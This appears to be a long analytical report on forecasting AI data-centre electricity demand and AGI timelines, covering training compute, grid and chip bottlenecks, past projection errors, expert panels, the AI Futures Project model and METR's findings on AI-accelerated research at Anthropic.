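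By 2026 the data on training runs and on power had diverged. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times GPT-4's total, but reaching 2 × 10²⁹ operations would require a further 400-fold increase. At fivefold growth a year from Grok 4's release, developers would reach that level in spring 2029, but they have disclosed no run larger than Grok 4's.

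Data centre power has grown faster than the known training runs. The largest AI site in late 2026 had computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent use, it could complete 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 60 days, 12 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. Part of this gap may exist because companies keep some runs secret, and the site had only just reached that size. But the gap is also consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies seem to have enough chips for much bigger training runs and to be using them for other work. A forecast of 6-gigawatt sites could therefore come true even if nobody ever trains a model 10,000 times larger than GPT-4.

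Ostrovsky's more recent extrapolation is higher. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, a single run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest US power plant can produce about 7 gigawatts, so a company would probably have to link several sites by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

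### Adding up proposed projects

The third method, adding up requests for grid connections and announcements of new sites, is the easiest to carry out, but its results are also the most easily misread. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain would together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. Developers are unlikely to build most of that capacity.

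Double counting is one reason the totals are so high. Suppose a company needs one 300-megawatt site and does not know which network operator will connect it first. It applies in four regions, which adds 1,200 megawatts to the queues. When it accepts one offer and withdraws the other applications, the queues shrink by 900 megawatts. Companies also tend to request a larger connection than they need at first, because they install servers gradually. If the site draws 200 megawatts in its early years, the original 1,200 megawatts in the queues was six times its actual demand in that period.

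Announced capacity can also be counted more than once because several companies may share a site. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. Anyone who adds up all three companies' plans could count the same site three times.

A forecaster can correct for this by giving each project a probability based on how far it has progressed. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. This rule removes most speculative projects, but it also limits the forecast to the next two or three years, because builders haven't started on later sites. Even visible construction can stop, as it did when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

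The Stargate programme, run by OpenAI and its partners, had 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026, compared with projections of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Seven months later, the Abilene site alone had passed 0.8 gigawatts, so the low April figure was a poor guide to how quickly they could build.

### Why deployment needs its own estimate

Training needs depend on the plans of a handful of companies, while deployment needs depend on how much everyone else uses AI. The two also require different kinds of site. A company can train a model wherever it finds power and can pause the run if it has to. Once the model is deployed, people expect answers at once, so the company needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day.

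Developing a model also takes far more compute than its final training run. Ostrovsky reports that at three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. An estimate based only on the largest training run omits this other research, as well as deployment.

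For deployment, the basic calculation is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If a billion people sent ten such messages a day, the total would be 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a per cent of what data centres use.

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, finds that tasks such as agentic work and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If one in ten of those daily messages became an agent's job that used 500 times as much energy, the total would rise to about 112 terawatt-hours. But the IEA also finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least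 tenfold a year, which would cut the total to about 11 terawatt-hours within a year if usage did not grow. Small errors in the rate at which usage grows or energy per task falls soon make a large difference to the estimate, and companies publish too little about usage for outsiders to measure these rates well.

Section 1535's focus on deployment suits the Pentagon, though the act does not explain it. The department can buy access to models that companies have already trained, but it needs enough secure computing capacity to run them. If it wanted 100,000 agents working at once and each used a quarter of a 1.4-kilowatt chip, it would need 25,000 chips and, with Epoch AI's overheads, 73 megawatts of power. One or two large sites could supply that much, but a commander at a remote base or on a ship could not rely on them if communications failed. A projection for the whole AI industry would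 not show how much secure capacity the Pentagon needs or where it needs it.

### Official projections of electricity use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, makes the main American projection of data centre electricity use. It estimates how many servers of each type are in use, multiplies by their power draw and running time, and adds the electricity used for storage, networking and cooling. Its 2024 report to Congress gives a wide range for 2028 because it is uncertain how many GPUs will ship and how operators will run and cool them.

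The IEA similarly builds its global projection from the stock of equipment. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of the agency's first report on the subject in 2025, has a Base Case and three alternatives. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks, High Efficiency assumes better hardware and software, and Headwinds assumes slower adoption and tighter limits. Projected electricity use in 2035 ranges from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours across these cases.

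| Projection | Starting point | Projected use | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab 2024, United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 | 13 to 27% |
| IEA 2025, world | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 | 15% |
| IEA 2026, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |

The IEA's figure for 2030 barely changed between editions, but it now thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth less likely, and it sees more room for high growth after 2030. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* adds another reason for caution, the "profound uncertainty" caused by the Hormuz crisis.

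Most data-centre electricity still goes to ordinary computing, such as websites and company databases. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use, from about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 465 by 2030, according to Enlit World. Epoch AI estimated from a separate count of chips that the world's AI power capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to use 160 to 210 terawatt-hours a year at typical rates. Average capacity during 2025 was lower, so the estimate supports the figure of about 155.

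For 2030 the estimates differ much more. The IEA's 465 terawatt-hours would require 66 to 88 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, while Ostrovsky calculates that the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues. The IEA's projection implies that electricity use at AI-focused sites will grow by about 25 per cent a year, down from 50 per cent in 2025. The IEA has good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a committee that adopted its central figure would be assuming that the growth rate halves almost at once.

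### The position in autumn 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and the figures do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If the chips' energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the electricity needed by each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year.

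Capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which are better suited to producing long outputs for many users at once. A forecast of deployment that multiplied chip sales by the previous year's number of agents per chip would have been far too low.

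Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists these as the largest AI sites at the end of November:

| Site | Main user or owner | Power for computing (MW) | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
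| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's chips do fewer operations per watt. Power is therefore only a rough measure of a company's position in AI. The order of the top two is also uncertain, since either estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

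Epoch AI covers 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. It estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. If the other sites use a similar amount of power per unit of compute, the world total is about 44 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would pass 4 gigawatts in spring 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 gigawatts. Companies can build a large site in under two years, so one not yet started could still be larger than Fairwater by then. Otherwise, growth in the largest site's capacity will slow, even if companies add as much capacity across more sites.

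### What could slow construction

A developer can build a data centre faster than a utility can build power lines and substations. In the United States, many developers now plan to generate their own electricity from gas. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, but satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects. On-site plants have to be 30 to 70 per cent larger than the demand they serve, because they have no grid to draw on when a turbine fails or demand jumps. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers cannot keep up.

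Epoch AI thinks power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe, mainly because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at 80 per cent would spend about $560 million a year on electricity, while building and equipping it costs about $30 billion. Its owner could pay twice the normal price for power and hardly change the cost of its AI. Grids also have spare capacity for most of the year, since utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts more if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent, the equivalent of shutting down for 22 hours at peak times. Operators would lose some computing time and have to show that they could reduce their load on request. Slow grid connections are therefore more likely to delay sites or move them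 elsewhere than to set a fixed limit on how much can be built.

**Chip production.** The chip industry cannot quickly fix shortages by spending more. An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited output in 2025. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists memory and packaging as bottlenecks, alongside turbines, transformers and grid connections. Because data centres need chips to do any computing, forecasts for the next two years are probably more reliable if they are based on memory and packaging capacity than on announced data centres.

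Output can still rise quickly once a supplier has the parts. Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

**Finance.** The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for at most 23 gigawatts, since some of it goes on other things. Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026 five of these companies would be investing more than their operations bring in, so they increasingly need to borrow or sell shares. But when Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans in August, it concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit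 on frontier compute. A sudden loss of confidence would affect projects that have not started much more than those half built, so it might not affect capacity for a year or two.

On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

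The evidence for these complaints is mixed. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76 per cent rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. But an earlier Berkeley Lab study found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower retail prices, since more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

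Forecasters have little experience estimating how local votes against data centres affect total capacity. A rejected developer may apply in the next county, which would delay national capacity but not reduce it. If many counties refuse, developers will run out of places that have both power and willing neighbours. So far, developers have kept proposing projects despite growing opposition. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026. Some of those may be projects that another town had already rejected, which would be another source of double counting.

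### How accurate were earlier electricity projections?

Congress has ordered a forecast like this before. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Congress that the country's servers and data centres had used about 61 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2006 and would use 107 in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used about 70 terawatt-hours in 2014, only 4 per cent more than in 2010. That implies about 68 in 2011, so the EPA's projection was more than 50 per cent too high, and use had grown by about 7 terawatt-hours since 2006 rather than the projected 46. The later figures are also estimates, because nobody meters every server room, and Berkeley Lab has since lowered its figure for 2014 to 58.

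The EPA had overestimated the number of servers and underestimated how much more efficiently companies would use them. The recession of 2008 reduced purchases. Many servers had also been running at around a tenth of their capacity, and new software let one machine do the work of several. Companies then moved their computing from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, which used much less energy for cooling. The EPA knew about most of these possibilities. Its report included scenarios in which better management cut electricity use by more than 20 per cent and the best available practices cut it by 45 per cent. Actual use fell between those two, so the scenarios were more accurate than the report's trend projection.

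A study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues found that the computing done in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent.

Berkeley Lab then made the opposite error and underestimated demand. In 2016 it projected that US data centres would use 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, but it later estimated that they had already used 76 in 2018. AI servers helped push the total to 176 in 2023. The earlier savings were partly a one-time gain from moving to the cloud, so forecasts that assumed they would continue were too low.

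A more recent global projection, published by the IEA in early 2024, put the electricity use of data centres and cryptocurrency mining in 2026 at between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours, with a central case of about 800. It looks too high mainly because of the way people quote it. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, for example, cites an estimate that data centres could approach 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, which is the top of the IEA's range. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and even 20 per cent growth would bring that only to about 580, but mining uses well over 100 by itself. With mining included, the result for 2026 will probably fall inside the range and below the central case.

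The IEA's first dedicated AI projection has been accurate so far. Global data-centre electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, in line with what the agency had expected. One year is an easy test, though, because companies had already ordered most of the chips that determined the result.

The causes of the EPA's error are less likely to produce a similar one today. The EPA's typical data centre in 2006 used as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing, whereas Google's overheads averaged 9 per cent in 2025. AI sites also run at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so operators cannot save much by filling idle machines. Further savings must come from better chips and from models that need fewer operations per task, and companies have so far used those savings to run larger models and more agents. If the IEA's figure for 2030 is wrong by up to the same proportion as the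 EPA's, in either direction, the world's data centres will use between 600 and 1,500 terawatt-hours that year.

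## When do forecasters expect AGI, and why do they disagree?

To estimate when AGI will arrive, forecasters survey large numbers of experts, question a standing panel that includes people with a record of accurate forecasts, or build a model of AI progress and run it forward. They need these methods because forecasts of how many chips companies will have in 2030 do not show whether any of those chips will be running AGI. In 2026 the main panel put AGI at around the middle of the century, while the best-known group of modellers thought AI might well outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

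### Surveys and standing panels

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents gave quick impressions without checking them for consistency.

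The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. It surveys the same people repeatedly, including AI scientists, company staff, economists and superforecasters, to show whether individuals are changing their minds. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. This is good evidence of skill, but tournaments need questions that organisers can score soon, so nobody has tested these people on forecasts 20 years ahead.

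*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the AGI forecast the panel made in April and May. To meet the institute's standard for AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked the panel when more than half its members would agree that such a system exists.

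The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance, and a date of 2047.

Accounting for this assumption by multiplying the experts' answers together gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

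Panel members think AI could transform society without reaching AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, well above their implied chance of AGI by then.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts give some reason to think it expects AGI too late. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time are still about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, the best models on METR's chart reached that level in November 2026. But AI has improved fastest at software, and the panel's definition of AGI requires mastering every desk job.

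### Cotra's comparison with the brain

Models derive a date for AGI from guesses about its causes, rather than guessing the date directly. The most influential early model was in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train an AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation would be needed. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She put most of her weight on estimates between those two, based on how much computation it might take to train a neural network about as capable as the brain. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when a developer could afford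 each amount. Her median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended heavily on how she weighted them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 20 times the compute of a human lifetime, but GPT-4 did not transform the world. Newer models still project compute and algorithms together, as she did, but calibrate the projection to how much AI is already speeding up work inside AI companies instead of to the brain.

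### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its model works in these steps:

1. The forecasters project three inputs for the leading company: training compute, compute for experiments, and the number of human researchers.
2. They estimate how much AI already speeds up programming there and how quickly that effect is growing. This sets the level of capability at which an Automated Coder arrives, meaning an AI so good that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
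3. The model combines human and AI programmers with experiment compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Together they determine how fast algorithms improve.
4. The company trains a new model with the better algorithms. That model is a better programmer and researcher, and the cycle repeats.
5. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates.
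6. Each forecaster adjusts the result for things the model leaves out.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains step 2 with a simple calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers at the leading company twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

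The starting values are hard to measure. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true figure in August was 1.2, and November 2027 if it was 2 but the gain doubled every 3.6 months.

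The group also tried anchoring the model to METR's task lengths and to the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which is mildly reassuring, though he chose the inputs for each himself.

The three forecasters' final dates for an Automated Coder in August were much further apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
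| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Some of that distance comes from step 6. As the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because good training data might run short. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

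### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project had discarded its forecast dates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

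Outsiders cannot check the second figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. The first figure is also less secure than it looks, because including models from every developer reduces it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If Anthropic was partly catching up, as its late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning suggests, some of the speed-up will not last.

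Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. They now focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. They estimated its date in several ways:

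| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent, so some of their medians for something like AGI fall before the end of 2027 and others after it.

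The methods share much of their evidence because they rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is the weakest because it comes from the few runs to which the model had given a very low probability. When an estimate depends on such unlikely runs, the model's structure may be wrong as well as its settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

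They had also changed their minds before. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise often, but a ministry that planned around any one of these medians would have had to rewrite its plan within months.

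### Definitions or views of the world?

Published dates for AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. In the AI Impacts survey, answers differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about occupations or tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI.

Definitions cannot explain why the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree. The Project's definition of AI that can automate all white-collar work requires the AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as strict as the panel's definition of AGI, or stricter. If only definitions differed, the Project's date would be later. Yet its members give their milestone at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's experts imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

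The forecasts' conditions explain a little more of the gap. The panel counts AGI as having arrived only once it is on sale at a reasonable price and most members agree that it exists. Its dates allow for wars and regulation, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically possible. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. These differences might explain several years of the gap, or more if a forecaster expects a long pause, but they are unlikely to explain more than twenty. Most of the remaining gap must come from different beliefs about how AI progress works.

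The August table isolates those beliefs, because Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same milestone and model. Their medians were 26 months apart and their 90 per cent dates 40 years apart. Lifland took seriously the possibility that some obstacle would delay automation for decades, while Kokotajlo largely did not.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split when Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public the same questions in August. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of staff thought AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

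The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They disagreed about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much time it saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that Anthropic's economic model projected US growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030 based on the median staff member's answers, and 5.4 per cent based on the median adult's. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

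Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and use AI on work that suits it, so their answers are informed. But they also chose to join an AI company, and many own part of it, so their answers are far from neutral. A Nobel-level discovery is also a narrower milestone than AGI, because a system could make one and still be very bad at running a payroll. Someone could therefore agree with the 91 per cent and still accept the panel's date of 2050.

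Officials' views are less well documented. The range of dates from the September 2025 Capitol meeting came from a discussion among invited participants, not a survey.

### When automated research speeds itself up

Forecasts depend most on what forecasters believe about automated AI research. If AI improves the software used to make AI, and each improved version speeds up the next round of work, progress could accelerate even without more chips. Progress could also slow, because researchers find the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones for later.

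In a simple model with a fixed number of chips, which of these outcomes occurs depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the pace of work. The work needed for the next doubling also grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

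| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 months |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Two forecasters can therefore agree about today's AI, yet one may expect the next 32-fold improvement to take a year and a half and the other fifteen years. No real process would follow the bottom row forever, since r must fall as the remaining improvements run out.

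The table also assumes that twice as much research labour produces twice as much research, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour alone raises total effort by only 41 per cent. In that case, the loop with r = 2 stops accelerating and every doubling takes six months. With r = 1, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes 12.

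Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each. More capable models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because research labour seems to have grown very quickly during what amounted to two years of ordinary progress. The third stage also looks a little stronger.

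Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed although its training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of compute could still cap progress at several times the current pace, and Anthropic has not sped up enough to test that. He concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability, is more likely than he had thought but "could still go either way".

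### How large is the effect on researchers?

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a speed-up of about tenfold for the people doing the research. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If research needs labour and experiment compute equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

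Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra compares this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Her estimate is strikingly close to theirs, but it depends on weighting labour and compute equally, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of self-improving AI, and the short task lengths he found in companies' internal records are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of everything a researcher does.

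P-Zero Research tested AI's research taste directly. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that, in preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose results can be checked. The evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves.

This matters because the more an AI researcher learns from each experiment, the less a shortage of chips holds research back. But the most important choices at an AI company concern training runs that cost millions and take months, so nobody can try several approaches and compare them. Also, when the newest models designed tests for AI, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, so good taste in one kind of research may not carry over to others.

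METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about six years of AI progress happening in two, a threefold rate. The groups were too small for the difference between their medians to mean much. Anthropic's rate of progress is now roughly double what it was, so the event has not happened, but both medians would probably be higher today.

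### The case for slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change determines the pace of its effects. They reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are.

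Narayanan and Kapoor had made part of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, using the history of electricity. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. The finding that AI has raised coding activity far more than software releases fits the same pattern.

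Most of this argument is about consequences and does not conflict with an early date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, depends on whether a system can outperform professionals at an acceptable price, so a hospital that takes ten years to adopt the system does not delay the date. But Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that gap keeps growing, AI could prove theorems for years before it could replace a good head teacher, and AGI by the panel's definition would come late.

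They take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence, which is where they differ most from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Slow adoption should matter least at an AI company, because its staff are keen, its work is already digital, and it can reorganise in weeks. METR's report suggests that Anthropic has done so. If the research that computers can check is enough to make AI better at open-ended work, that improvement may come soon after AI automates research. Otherwise, faster research will widen the chasm, and benchmark scores will rise much faster than AI's effect on the economy.

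Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Reforming institutions and building resilience would both still be useful if AGI came in 2028, though there would be much less time for either.

### How a policy choice enters the forecast

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who quotes them as predictions of what will happen is assuming there won't be one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and a 25 per cent chance that governments halt frontier development before it arrives. The overall chance that it arrives by then is 45 per cent, which is 60 per cent of the remaining 75.

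Forecasters can also use a model to estimate what a particular policy would do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the Project's model this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep using existing models to improve algorithms during the delay, and the training run can use those improvements when it starts.

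Amodei also proposed slowing the loop itself by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, and committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) independently ran the same forecasting model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
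|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
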